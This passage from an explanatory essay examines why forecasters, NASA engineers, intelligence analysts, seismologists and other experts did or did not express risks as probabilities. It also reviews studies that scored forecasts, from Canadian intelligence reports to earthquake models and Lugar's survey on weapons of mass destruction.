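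Those sets exist because forecasters started giving numbers. Forecasters could always see whether it rained, but nobody can calculate the calibration of "rain likely" until someone decides what probability it means. Numbers therefore make possible the feedback that helps improve them. Intelligence analysts are in the position that forecasters were in before 1965. They learn the outcomes of many of their everyday judgments within months, but they write most of those judgments in words, so they learn less from the outcomes than they could.

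American forecasters decided in 1965 to express the chance of precipitation in numbers, without needing a contract or a scandal to prompt them. *Misinterpretations of Precipitation Probability Forecasts* (Murphy, Lichtenstein et al., 1980) attributes this to the advantages of numbers, which were less ambiguous than words and which users could factor into their own decisions.

### Would a number keep people at home?

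Some meteorologists later wanted to withdraw the rain probabilities because they thought the public misunderstood them. Murphy and colleagues tested this on 79 people in Eugene, Oregon, most of them students. Only 39% knew that a 30% chance of rain refers to rain at a particular place, rather than somewhere in the forecast area. Even fewer (28%) interpreted "precipitation is likely" correctly, so removing the number would not have helped. About 90% understood that an 80% chance of rain meant the same as a 20% chance of no rain. Still, the belief that numbers confuse people discouraged forecasters from giving probabilities for other kinds of weather.

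The worry was more serious for hurricanes, because local officials feared that residents who heard a 30% chance would not evacuate. Some crowded stretches of coast need to start evacuating 30 hours before an extremely severe hurricane arrives, when forecasters can't give any one town more than about a 30% chance of hurricane conditions because they don't know exactly where the storm will go.

In 1983, while the National Weather Service was deciding whether and how to introduce hurricane probabilities, the geographer Jay Baker tested this fear. NOAA's *Public Response to Hurricane Probability Forecasts* (1984) describes interviews with 400 residents of the Florida coast. Each considered 16 imaginary storms and said whether they would evacuate. A quarter of the residents heard no probabilities, and the rest heard the chances that each storm would strike their area and others nearby.

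The probabilities had little or no effect. People were slightly more willing to leave if their area's chance was clearly higher than their neighbours', and slightly less willing if it was clearly lower. Local officials' advice mattered far more. It is easier to say you would leave than to leave, but this applied equally to people who had heard no numbers.

The harm explanation can therefore correctly describe experts' motives even when the experts are wrong about how the public would react. Officials who believe that a number will keep people at home have a reason to withhold it.

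### The study NASA threw away

NASA stopped calculating the risk of its flights and later resumed. According to an early version of its guide to probabilistic risk assessment, "legend has it" that somebody early in the Apollo programme calculated the chance of sending astronauts to the Moon and bringing them back, and that the chance was so low that the agency lost interest in such calculations.

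There is good evidence for the story that NASA stopped calculating risk because its Apollo estimates were so pessimistic. In 1986 NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, told a congressional hearing that the estimates were "so pessimistic that we threw away the study", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Estimate of Rocket Risk Disputed*. Jones, in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, puts the calculated chance of success at under 5% and adds that the agency's administrator feared the numbers "could do irreparable harm". Jones works for NASA but wrote long afterwards from earlier accounts, so the 5% figure is less certain than the decision to stop the analysis.

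*Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle* (Paté-Cornell and Dillon, 2001) explains that the estimates were too pessimistic because the analysts dealt with uncertainty by using cautious figures for each subsystem instead of average ones. The effect of this caution compounds across subsystems. Suppose a mission needs 100 subsystems to work and each has a 0.1% chance of failing. The mission succeeds about 90% of the time. If the analysts enter a cautious 1% for each subsystem, the calculated chance of success falls to 37%, and if they enter 3%, it falls below 5%. When the real missions went well, NASA's managers blamed the method for the pessimistic estimates.

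NASA turned to lists of the parts whose failure could destroy a spacecraft, ranking them by the consequences of failure and not by its likelihood. People there still casually quoted failure rates of one in 100,000 or one in a million per flight, but as a way to express confidence. The physicist Richard Feynman examined these claims for the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*. NASA officials had written that because the shuttle carried people, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the chance was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

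Launching plutonium required a real calculation of the risk. In 1986 NASA planned to launch two plutonium-powered spacecraft, and the White House wanted the odds of a nuclear accident before it approved such flights. A panel from several agencies used the record of 1,903 earlier solid-fuel rocket launches to estimate the chance that a booster would fail at one in 1,000. NASA's figure was one in 100,000. A panel member said they "couldn't stretch the historical data" to match it.

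This is the clearest comparison available. The agency, engineers and boosters were the same, but because of the rule, flights carrying plutonium got a risk analysis, while ordinary flights with astronauts relied on "engineering judgment". The rule did not ensure an honest estimate, however. According to Jones, one study for the plutonium flights found that solid rockets had failed in about one launch in 40, but NASA decided to assume one in 1,000 or even one in 10,000. The Air Force complained that this had no quantitative justification.

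Challenger broke up on 28 January 1986, on the shuttle's 25th flight. The chance of losing a shuttle within 25 flights was 22% if the true risk was one in 100 per flight, as some engineers thought, but 0.025% if it was one in 100,000, as managers said. The 24 earlier successes had given little reason to prefer either figure, but a loss within 25 flights was almost 900 times as likely under the engineers' figure as under the managers'.

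NASA then reviewed the shuttle, and its list of critical items grew from 2,369 to 4,686. Engineers could not fix all of them, and the list did not show which ones contributed most to the danger. Managers still objected that risk analysis was expensive and that degrees of belief were too "subjective". Paté-Cornell and Dillon write that this attitude lasted until it was clear that nothing better was available for a machine with so short a record. A risk analysis of the shuttle's heat shield found that 15% of the tiles accounted for 85% of the risk from tile failures, so inspectors knew where to look first.

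The later estimates were also much closer to the actual loss rate. The study NASA had to fund before launching the plutonium-powered Galileo spacecraft gave a median risk of one in 78 per flight. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights before retiring the fleet, or about one in 68. According to the second edition of NASA's guide, the agency now sets probabilistic safety requirements for crewed flights to the International Space Station.

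### Trust in numbers

After Challenger, outsiders no longer accepted NASA's engineering judgment. The Rogers Commission called the agency's view of the risks too optimistic, and a National Research Council panel recommended quantitative methods. This fits the argument of the historian Theodore Porter's *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that experts adopt strict methods of calculation mainly because people outside the profession don't trust them. His UCLA profile links systematic calculation to a political culture that distrusts elites and even, in a way, experts. In Triple Canopy's *The Greatest Number*, Porter says that experts left alone would use their judgment flexibly and make exceptions where they seemed necessary.

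*In Numbers We Trust*, Jerome Ravetz's 1997 review in Issues in Science and Technology, highlights several of Porter's cases. The US Army Corps of Engineers needed a reputation for impartiality when Congress was deciding which rivers and harbours to improve, so it calculated the costs and benefits of each project. High-energy physicists, whose work is as mathematical as any, rely heavily on personal judgments of which colleagues to believe. They trust one another and have less need for a public procedure.

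Insurance is the most surprising case. Victorian actuaries calculated for a living, but when the British government wanted insurance firms to use standard accounting methods, accountants and actuaries resisted. They said regulators should rely on their skill, and that too much openness would alarm the public. This is the harm explanation, and it came from a profession that now seems the most comfortable with numbers. The actuaries were already calculating, but distrust could have forced them to do it in public and by a common rule.

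Ravetz admires the book but doubts that numbers can end an argument between powerful interests. In the 1930s the Army engineers and a rival agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, each produced cost-benefit analyses that favoured its own mission. When the railways opposed a canal or river project, the dispute shifted to whether the experts were competent, which shows that an agency still needs people to trust its calculations.

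Porter's thesis has more trouble explaining intelligence analysis. After the September 2001 attacks and the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons, Congress had as much reason to distrust intelligence analysts as NASA's critics had to distrust its engineers, yet the analysts ended up with an approved list of words. Nuclear strategists didn't produce a number either. According to Johns Hopkins APL, a defence research laboratory, Hellman's call for studies of how likely deterrence is to fail ultimately led Congress to order the National Academies study. The study's committee reported that an overall number might have little or no relevance to policy.

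These cases fit a narrower version of the thesis, in which distrust leads to a procedure that outsiders can check. For a rocket booster, that procedure can be a calculation from past launches, but there may be no data for calculating a foreign leader's intentions. A probability would then be another expert judgment of the kind outsiders had stopped trusting. A fixed vocabulary at least lets outsiders see whether the analysts followed the rules.

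Distrust often follows a disaster, which may explain the timing of many changes. Insurers adopted catastrophe models after Hurricane Andrew, and Japan turned from predictions to long-term probabilities after the Kobe earthquake. But a failure discredits the old practice without showing what should replace it. The inquiry into the 1976 swine flu programme advised the health secretary not to demand numbers from doctors.

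### Blame

Fear of blame is difficult to test as an explanation because experts rarely admit to it. The 1976 advisers kept their figures out of the meeting, as they might if they feared blame, but they said their reason was professional. Italy has kept its weekly earthquake forecasts from the public since they began in 2013, a few months after the L'Aquila convictions. The timing suggests that the decision may reflect fear of blame, though many countries with no such trial publish no forecasts either.

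Avoiding a number doesn't protect anyone very well. The L'Aquila case concerned a reassurance given in words. According to Heard, Friedman reads past intelligence failures as showing that analysts get into trouble as often for failing to deal seriously with uncertainty as for being too specific. Insurers keep estimating risks even though their mistakes cost them money.

Fear of blame could encourage experts to give numbers as well as discourage them, because a forecaster who says 30% can claim to have allowed for either outcome. In Eugene, seven of the 78 people who answered the question thought that weather forecasters used percentages so that they would never be completely wrong. To test the blame explanation properly, researchers would first need to specify when fear of blame encourages numbers and when it discourages them.

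### Seven explanations and seven cases

In the table, "fits" means a community behaves as the explanation predicts, and "against" means it mostly does the opposite. "Unclear" means the evidence doesn't show which.

| Explanation | Nuclear strategists | Intelligence analysts | Epidemiologists | Seismologists | Insurers | Weather forecasters | NASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Fits | Against | Fits | Partly | Partly | Partly | Against |
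| Requirement | Fits | Fits | Partly | Fits | Partly | Against | Fits |
| Distrust | Against | Partly | Unclear | Partly | Partly | Unclear | Fits |
| Blame | Unclear | Partly | Partly | Partly | Against | Against | Unclear |
| Adversary | Partly | Partly | Against | Fits | Against | Fits | Against |
| Harm | Partly | Against | Against | Against | Unclear | Partly | Fits |
| Training | Unclear | Partly | Fits | Unclear | Unclear | Partly | Partly |

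A requirement to give numbers fits the cases best. The adversary explanation, that experts avoid numbers when an opponent can react, fits seismologists and weather forecasters, who have no adversary and give numbers. It doesn't explain why epidemiologists and NASA, who had no adversary either, avoided them. Nuclear strategists do face an enemy who can react, but the real obstacle is probably that no one can test any part of the problem repeatedly.

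Seven cases can't establish a cause on their own. Seven conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 128 ways, and seven cases can cover at most seven of those combinations. Many explanations would fit so few cases, and another author could reasonably change some of the entries. The communities also borrow methods from one another. Fault trees spread from missiles to spacecraft, and pandemic modellers took their methods from storm insurance, so two fields that both give numbers may not be independent cases.

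Comparisons within a single organisation are stronger evidence because fewer things change at once. NASA's plutonium flights are the best example, but the rule requiring numbers also brought in an outside panel, so the effect of the requirement is hard to separate from the effect of distrust. Canada's intelligence service might be a better case for separating the two. Its analysts adopted numbers while studying much the same kind of adversary as the Americans. A history of who asked for those numbers, and why, would be more useful than an eighth column in the table.

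## How accurate are the forecasts that can be scored?

The Canadian analysts who adopted numbers also left a record that researchers could score. From March 2005 to December 2011, 15 analysts covering the Middle East and Africa for the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat gave most of their forecasts one of nine probabilities, from 0 to 10 out of 10. For example, they gave a 1 out of 10 chance that either of two unnamed countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. The numbers appeared only in internal versions of the reports, and the finished versions sent to officials expressed the probabilities in words.

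*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) compared 1,514 strategic intelligence forecasts with what happened. The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.074, while saying 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

A Brier score depends on the questions as well as the forecaster, so Mandel and Barnes split it into three parts:

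Brier score = outcome variance − discrimination + calibration error

0.074 = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016

The outcome variance is the score a forecaster would get by giving every event the same probability, equal to the share of events that happened. The analysts' discrimination, which measures how well they separated events that happened from those that did not, removed 76% of that variance. The calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies. Its square root is about 0.127, so the typical gap was about 13 percentage points.

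Most of that gap came from underconfidence. Events the analysts called likely happened more often than they predicted, and events they called unlikely happened less often. They were most underconfident about hard questions and about questions that mattered most to policymakers.

Mandel and Barnes found that they could shrink the typical gap to less than 5 points by making the forecasts more extreme, changing 75% to 90%, 90% to 100%, and 10% to 0%. This works well on average, but it would turn a warning of a 10% chance of war into a forecast of no chance. The analysts' scale also had nothing between 0 and 10%, so we can't tell from their record whether they could distinguish a 1% danger from a 0.1% one.

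### Were the questions easy?

Some of the analysts' forecasts were too vague to score. About 16% used words such as "could" or "might" and had no number, and about 20% of the numbered forecasts had ambiguous outcomes. Leaving these out may have made the analysts look slightly more accurate than they were. When Mandel and Barnes counted every vague forecast as 50%, the average Brier score rose only to 0.097.

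The psychologists Tetlock and Mellers (2014) argued in *Judging political judgment* that many of the Canadian questions may have been easy. Of the forecasts, 96% covered less than a year, and more than half earned a perfect or nearly perfect score. Mandel and Barnes had asked experts to rate the difficulty of each question, but only after the outcomes were known, when hindsight can make a surprising outcome look obvious. Tetlock's earlier study of political experts found much worse forecasts and considerable overconfidence, but those experts answered anonymously and often had to look five or more years ahead.

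The follow-up study *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* scored 2,013 forecasts from intelligence reports by translating their verbal probabilities into numbers. The forecasts were again accurate and underconfident. Key judgments, the most important conclusions, which usually open a report, were as accurate as the rest. Easy, minor forecasts therefore can't account for the good results, though the key judgments may have been fairly easy too.

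Miller (2021), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, examined 199 judgments that American intelligence agencies made from 1957 to 1966 about which countries intended to build nuclear weapons. Close to 80% of the testable judgments were correct, with accuracy rising from very low in the late 1950s to very high in the 1960s. Miller concludes that the agencies learned from their early failures. This is encouraging for forecasters of slow-moving dangers, because the agencies improved within a decade on a subject where feedback takes years. But the study covers one subject in one period, and a run of easier cases could have produced some of the improvement.

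### Sixty-three thousand quick judgments

Friedman's 2025 study of 1,894 national security officials found the opposite bias. The officials came from more than 40 NATO members and partner countries and were attending military colleges. Each official read 30 to 40 statements and estimated the chance that each was true, for a total of 63,130 judgments. Most statements concerned current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Others were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

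Statements that officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Even when they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% would have done better by answering 50% to everything. The statements they rated more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence worsened their scores more than this knowledge improved them.

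Friedman had some officials answer with phrases from an official American list instead of percentages, and they too were overconfident. Statements they called "almost certain" were true 68% of the time, and those they gave a "remote chance" were true 12% of the time. The current American scale defines these phrases as 95–99% and 1–5%.

The officials were also too ready to believe whichever statement they were shown. Friedman asked some of them for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average answers should add up to 100%, but across 280 such pairs the sum averaged 110%. An agency that asks only "How likely is an attack?" may therefore get a higher figure than one that asks its analysts to divide 100% among an attack, a bluff and a routine exercise.

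A randomly chosen group of officials spent about two minutes reading about the overconfidence of earlier participants before answering. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others. Nearly all of the improvement came from giving less extreme answers. They still scored worse than someone who always answered 50% would have.

### Why the two records disagree

A minister who is told that there is a 10% chance of a coup should raise the figure to about 32% if it has the same bias as Friedman's survey answers, but lower it towards zero if it has the same bias as the Canadian reports.

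The survey measured officials' first impressions, whereas a Canadian forecast began with a regional specialist and then went through a manager and often other experts and officials. An analyst who finds little evidence on a question can also leave it out of a report, while the survey asked each official about dozens of subjects. Friedman doesn't claim that the survey reflects finished analysis, but he argues that first impressions still matter because they anchor later thinking and leaders often decide in a hurry.

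Differences in accountability may explain why the two groups err in opposite directions. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts who must defend their work to managers and sceptical readers become cautious, especially on important questions. The survey respondents received private feedback on their biases but did not have to defend any particular answer. Nobody has randomly assigned intelligence analysts to write either accountable or anonymous reports on the same questions, so the effect of accountability is hard to separate from those of expertise and review.

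Question difficulty is another possible cause. People are usually overconfident on hard questions and less so, or even underconfident, on easy ones. If the survey was hard and the Canadian questions were easy, this pattern alone could produce both results. But within the Canadian record, the analysts were more underconfident on the harder questions, the reverse of the usual pattern. Tetlock and Mellers would answer that even the harder Canadian questions may have been easy by other standards.

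Training that helps one group could harm the other. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* criticizes agencies for warning analysts about overconfidence without checking whether those analysts are overconfident or underconfident. Friedman advises officials who think something is likely to treat the chance as closer to 60% than 90%. That advice would have helped most of his respondents but made the Canadian forecasts worse. An agency has to score its own forecasts to know which correction to apply.

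### Does the last digit matter?

The largest set of scored political forecasts comes from the Good Judgment Project, which recruited more than 2,000 volunteers for a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. They made nearly a million forecasts. Friedman reports that they were moderately overconfident as a group, since events they gave a 95% chance happened about 85% of the time. In a randomized test, an hour of online training made forecasters significantly more accurate. According to Tetlock and Mellers, whose group ran the project and won the tournament, its best teams had Brier scores similar to those of the Canadian analysts over similar time spans.

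Friedman and colleagues used these forecasts in their test of rounding probabilities to match official phrases. On the American scale, for example, 58% and 78% are both "likely", and both round to about 68%. Rounding made the scores worse, and not only when the original probabilities were extreme. If the differences it removed had been mostly noise, the scores should have stayed the same or even improved.

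These questions had deadlines and answers that later became known, so forecasters could learn how much a difference of a few percentage points affected their scores. The result doesn't show that they could distinguish a one-in-1,000 danger from a one-in-10,000 danger.

### Eleven years of daily earthquake forecasts

Seismologists have tested their forecasts more strictly than any intelligence agency has. From August 2007 to August 2018, the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, an international group of scientists, ran 27 models that forecast the next day's earthquakes in California, producing 51,625 forecasts.

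*A benchmark database of ten years of prospective next-day earthquake forecasts* (Serafini, Bayona and colleagues, 2025) describes a test whose organisers fixed the rules in advance. Research groups handed over their code, and a testing centre ran it without them. Every model used the same earthquake catalogue and the same map of California, divided into squares of a tenth of a degree. At midnight Universal Time, each model used only earthquakes that had already happened to forecast the expected number in every square for each tenth of a magnitude. Modellers therefore could not adjust a forecast after seeing the result or drop an awkward earthquake, as the Parkfield forecasters had dropped the one in 1934.

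*Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California* (Bayona, Serafini and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. It concentrates on the 21 models that forecast earthquakes of about magnitude 4 and above. There were 597 such earthquakes. A model passed a test if the observed earthquakes were consistent with its forecasts.

| What the test compared | Models that passed, out of 21 |
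|---|---|
| Total number, assuming earthquakes are independent | 2 |
| Total number, allowing for clusters | 20 |
| Locations | 15 |
| Magnitudes | 20 |

The first two rows use the same forecasts and the same earthquakes. One model, STEP, forecast 398 earthquakes during its years of operation, and 332 occurred. If earthquakes were independent, the total would have a 95% chance of falling within about 39 of the forecast, so STEP failed the test that assumes independence. But one large earthquake can add dozens of aftershocks to the total, so totals vary much more from one period to another. When Bayona and colleagues estimated this variation from the historical record, they got a wider range, and STEP passed.

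The wider range is more realistic but makes the test easier to pass. A score of 20 out of 21 therefore shows that the models were not badly wrong about the total, but it doesn't show that they were precise. Nine of the 21 came within 20% of the observed number.

Location was harder to forecast. STEP concentrated its forecasts in too few squares after some large earthquakes. An early version of ETAS, a model in which every earthquake can trigger others, which can trigger more in turn, spread its forecasts too widely. Newer versions of ETAS did better, especially those that adjusted the spread to the amount of past activity nearby.

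All the models then operating forecast too few earthquakes for the days when the largest sequences began. These sequences included that of the magnitude 7.2 El Mayor–Cucapah earthquake near the Mexican border in April 2010, the largest earthquake of the period. The models base their forecasts mainly on recent earthquakes, so they assign a low probability to a large earthquake after a quiet period.

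These misses don't prove the probabilities were wrong. If a model correctly gave such a day a one-in-1,000 chance, about four would occur in 11 years on average. But people couldn't have used that forecast to decide which day to leave their homes.

The models were much more useful once an earthquake sequence had begun. For three of the large earthquakes, more than 80% of the models gave a range that included the actual number of earthquakes on a typical day in the following two weeks. After El Mayor–Cucapah, the models underestimated the number for two days because that earthquake produced more aftershocks than usual.

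Bayona and colleagues also compared the daily models with a fixed map of where earthquakes tend to happen. Much of the daily models' advantage comes from forecasting aftershocks. From late 2016 to 2018, when California was fairly quiet, the best models gave about seven times as much probability as the map, on average, to the places and magnitudes of the earthquakes that occurred (a gain of about 1.9 on the study's logarithmic scale). From January 2009 to September 2010, a period that included the El Mayor–Cucapah earthquake and its aftershocks, the best models gave about 350 times as much (a gain of almost 5.9).

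Forecasts covering several years did less well. Bayona, Savran and colleagues (2022), in *Prospective evaluation of multiplicative hybrid earthquake forecasting models in California*, tested 16 models that combined earlier ones. Some had clearly beaten a simple map of past small earthquakes on old data, but none was significantly better than the map on 40 new earthquakes between 2011 and 2020.

### Aftershock forecasts for the public

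The US Geological Survey has to publish its aftershock forecasts while people are still dealing with the damage from the first earthquake. After a magnitude 6.4 earthquake struck southwestern Puerto Rico in January 2020, the agency regularly gave the chances of further earthquakes over the next day, week, month and year. It archived each forecast, so researchers could later check what it had told the public.

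van der Elst, Hardebeck and colleagues (2022), in *Prospective and retrospective evaluation of the U.S. Geological Survey public aftershock forecast*, found that the forecasts performed well overall in the first year. They captured both the chance of at least one earthquake of a given size and the spread in the number of aftershocks. The forecasts came from a version of ETAS, which was a substantial improvement on the agency's standard model from 1989. But the behaviour of the sequence changed over time, and after three years van der Elst, Hardebeck and Michael (2023), in *A Three-Year Update on the Performance of the USGS Aftershock Forecasts*, reported that the model had only partly captured the change.

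Researchers had evaluated the U.S. Geological Survey's aftershock forecasts only for key sequences, according to Schneider, Barall and colleagues (2025) in *User-Centered Evaluation of the Performance of U.S. Geological Survey Aftershock Forecasts*. In preliminary tests on simulated aftershocks, they found that forecasts were more accurate and more precise when the model was adjusted using data from the ongoing sequence, but also more likely to underestimate the number of aftershocks.

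The better version depends on who uses it. A team searching a damaged building needs a forecast that doesn't underestimate the aftershocks. An engineer waiting for the shaking to stop before inspecting a bridge may worry more about a forecast that is too high, because it would delay repairs. Neither can choose between the versions using only an accuracy score that treats both errors alike.

### Combining epidemic forecasts

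During COVID-19, a public Forecast Hub in the United States collected weekly forecasts of deaths from dozens of research teams and combined them. The combined forecast was more consistently accurate than the individual models, though errors were still several times larger for forecasts 20 weeks ahead than for those one week ahead.

The advantage of combining forecasts is partly arithmetic. Suppose three models predict 800, 1,000 and 1,500 deaths next week, and 1,000 people die. The average forecast is 1,100, which is wrong by 100. One model was exactly right, but nobody knew in advance which one it would be, and someone who picked a model at random would have been wrong by 233 on average. In terms of squared error:

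error of the average = average error of the models − spread of their forecasts

In this example, 10,000 = 96,667 − 86,667. The more the models' forecasts differ, the more averaging them improves on picking one at random. If all the models share an error, such as the assumption that people won't change their behaviour, averaging doesn't remove it.

People without medical expertise can also forecast epidemics well if they practise. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* reports that experienced forecasters on the website Metaculus appear to have beaten specialists in disease modelling on several questions about the pandemic. In *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting*, a crowd's probabilities for disease events had a calibration error of 0.0043 when grouped by single percentage points and 0.0015 when grouped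 in steps of five. This means the probabilities typically differed from the observed frequencies by about 7 and 4 points, compared with 13 for the Canadian analysts, although the questions were different.

AI bots have nearly caught up with professional forecasters. On questions from May to August 2026, a team of the ten best bots statistically tied with a group of ten professionals, according to Metaculus's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

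### From frequent events to disasters

The most accurate of these forecasts were made days, weeks or months ahead, on subjects where outcomes were frequent enough for forecasters to correct their methods. *Long range subjective probability* scored forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of 5 to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders. Accuracy fell faster with time on topics where specialists had no advantage. A nuclear weapons programme takes years to build, which may give specialists more evidence than the politics of a future secession would.

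A good record on frequent questions may therefore reflect abilities that aren't used in forecasting rare disasters. The Canadian analysts had regional expertise and recent reporting, and the aftershock models had a stream of new earthquakes. There is no comparable stream of cases for nuclear wars or catastrophic pandemics.

An average score also hides the errors that matter most. Tetlock and Mellers remark that analysts whose only error was missing World War III should not expect public acclaim. Suppose an analyst with the Canadian record makes one more forecast, giving a world war a 1% chance just before it breaks out. The average Brier score rises from 0.0740 to 0.0746. If the analyst had given the war a 30% chance, the score would have risen to 0.0743.

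Forecasts are harder to judge when the event doesn't happen. Tetlock and Mellers imagine a question about whether Chinese and Japanese forces will have a fatal clash in the East China Sea by a certain date. If the date passes without one, the forecaster who gave the lowest probability gets the best score. But the two navies may have come so close to fighting that one nervous junior officer could have started it, in which case the forecaster who gave the higher probability understood the danger better.

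## Can numbers for the rarest events be tested?

Suppose one expert puts the chance of nuclear war at 1% a year and another puts it at 0.1%. The chance of going 80 years without such a war is 45% on the first estimate and 92% on the second, so someone who initially found the two experts equally credible should now favour the second by about 2 to 1. Shifting the odds to 20 to 1 would take about 330 years without nuclear war. The record helps even less with smaller estimates, since 80 years without nuclear war shift the odds between 0.1% and 0.01% a year by a factor of only 1.07.

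Quiet years can count strongly against high estimates, though. To find an upper bound, statisticians look for the annual risk, p, that would have left only a 5% chance of so quiet a period:

(1 − p)^80 = 0.05

This gives a 95% upper bound of 3.7% a year. Dividing 3 by the number of years gives nearly the same figure. If the risk had been a steady 10% a year, the chance of 80 quiet years would have been about one in 4,600. The bound applies to the average risk over the whole period, so it doesn't exclude a much higher risk in a single year, such as 1962 or next year.

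A war would be much stronger evidence, because it would be ten times as likely on the 1% figure as on the 0.1% figure. That would more than cancel the evidence from the 80 years before it. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, quote the astronomer Carl Sagan's remark that nobody can verify theories about the end of the world by experiment, "or at least, not more than once". They add that the historical record understates any kind of disaster that would have left nobody to record it.

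### Forecasts whose deadlines have passed

In late 2004 and early 2005, US Senator Richard Lugar sent a questionnaire to 132 specialists in national security and the spread of weapons, and 85 replied. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar 2005) reported their estimates for four kinds of attack.

| Attack | Five years, median | Five years, average | Ten years, median | Ten years, average |
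|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion | 10% | 16.4% | 20% | 29.2% |
| Major biological terrorism | 10% | 19.7% | 20% | 32.6% |
| Major chemical terrorism | 15% | 20.1% | 15% | 30.5% |
| Dirty bomb affecting much of a city | 25% | 27.1% | 40% | 39.8% |

*Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Booker, Baxter and Scouras, 2024) reports that none of these attacks had happened by mid-2023. A sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people in 2013, but Lugar had asked about attacks by terrorists, and Western governments blamed the Syrian state.

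Scouras's *Framing the Questions* lists several other experts' figures for nuclear terrorism from around the same time. In 2004 the political scientist Graham Allison thought an attack on America within a decade was more likely than not. In 2007 Matthew Bunn, a specialist in nuclear security, calculated a 29% chance within a decade. Also in 2007, the physicist Richard Garwin told Congress that the annual risk to an American or European city was 10–20%. By contrast, David Albright, who tracks nuclear programmes, had put the chance at less than 1% in ten years.

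One way to judge the higher forecasts is to compare each with a sceptic's 1% forecast for the same event over the same period.

| Forecast | Probability given | Chance of a quiet outcome | Shift in odds towards the sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lugar's experts, nuclear attack in ten years (average) | 29.2% | 71% | 1.4 to 1 |
| Lugar's experts, dirty bomb in ten years (average) | 39.8% | 60% | 1.6 to 1 |
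| Allison, ten years | Over 50% | Under 50% | At least 2 to 1 |
| Bunn, ten years | 29% | 71% | 1.4 to 1 |
| Garwin, ten years at his annual rate | 65–89% | 11–35% | 2.8 to 1 up to 9.2 to 1 |

Garwin's figure has lost the most credibility. If his rate had stayed constant, the chance of no attack in the 19 years after his testimony was between 1.4% and 14%. The other figures have lost less credibility and remain possible. Multiplying the shifts together would be a mistake, because four of the five rows concern nuclear attacks in overlapping decades, so the same attack-free years would be counted more than once.

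One decade without a nuclear attack can prove wrong only the forecasters who were certain there would be one. Four of Lugar's respondents had put the chance of an attack within ten years at 100%.

Booker and colleagues consider the experts poor predictors, and argue that good ones would mostly have given answers below about 10%. This is too harsh on the nuclear estimates. If the chance of a nuclear attack was 16.4% in each five-year period, the chance of four periods in a row without one was 49%. The criticism is fairer when all four kinds of attack are combined. Lugar thought the combined risk might be as high as 70% over ten years, which would leave as little as a 30% chance of no attack. Even people who trusted the experts should have lowered their estimates a little. In an illustrative calculation, Booker and colleagues updated the survey's ten-year answers on nuclear attack to account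 for the absence of one, and the average fell from 29.2% to 23.2%.

Lugar's questions about the spread of nuclear weapons are a better test, because the answers were counts. Of the 63 experts who predicted how many new countries would have nuclear weapons within 20 years, only three said fewer than two. The median answer was six. By 2025 the only new nuclear state was North Korea, which first tested a weapon in 2006. If new nuclear states appeared independently at a rate of six every 20 years, the chance of seeing one or none would be under 2%. One country's bomb can prompt its neighbours to build their own, so the true spread of outcomes is wider and the result is somewhat weaker evidence against the forecasts. It is still a reason to suspect that these experts overestimated threats, which the absence of attacks alone could hardly have shown.

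People also misjudge when such forecasts have failed. In December 2009, the nuclear policy blog Arms Control Wonk (2009) wrote that 2010 would have to be "a very gruesome year" for Lugar's five-year estimates to be valid. But a 27% chance of a dirty bomb could be a valid estimate even if no such attack occurred. Most people who used the survey didn't test it. Lugar had warned that it was not a scientific poll, yet Booker and colleagues found that 105 of the 119 documents citing it used its results without rejecting its methods.

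Allison (2018), however, in *Nuclear Terrorism*, attributed the absence of an attack to prevention, including the campaign against al-Qaeda and international summits on nuclear security. He then gave better-than-even odds of an attack in the decade that began in 2015, which has also ended without one. If both of his forecasts were right, the chance of two decades without an attack was under 25%, so the two decades together shift the odds towards the sceptic by about 4 to 1 or more.

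When a disaster doesn't happen, prevention may be the reason. Rowe and Beard point out that overestimating a danger can lead people to work harder to prevent it and so make it less likely. But a forecaster can offer this defence after any decade without a disaster. The defence would be easier to examine if the forecaster had given two probabilities at the start, one with the expected precautions and one without, although only the first could ever be scored.

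Forecasts of bird flu were closer to the outcome, so they reveal less. *Expert judgments of pandemic influenza risks* (Bruine De Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues, 2006) surveyed 19 medical experts and 17 experts from related fields at a meeting on pandemic flu. The medical experts gave a median chance of about 15% that H5N1 would begin to spread efficiently between people within three years. The non-medical experts thought it much more likely. The virus did not spread this way, an outcome to which the medical experts had in effect given 85%. A sceptic who said 1% would have done better than the medical experts by a factor of less than 1.2, and anyone who said 50% would have done worse by a factor of 1.7.

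A flu pandemic began in 2009, around the deadline, but the virus was swine flu. An expert whose real worry was flu pandemics in general gets no credit for that, because the question was only about H5N1. Both groups had also predicted very high death tolls if H5N1 spread, but nobody can score those predictions because the condition was never met.

### Many places instead of many years

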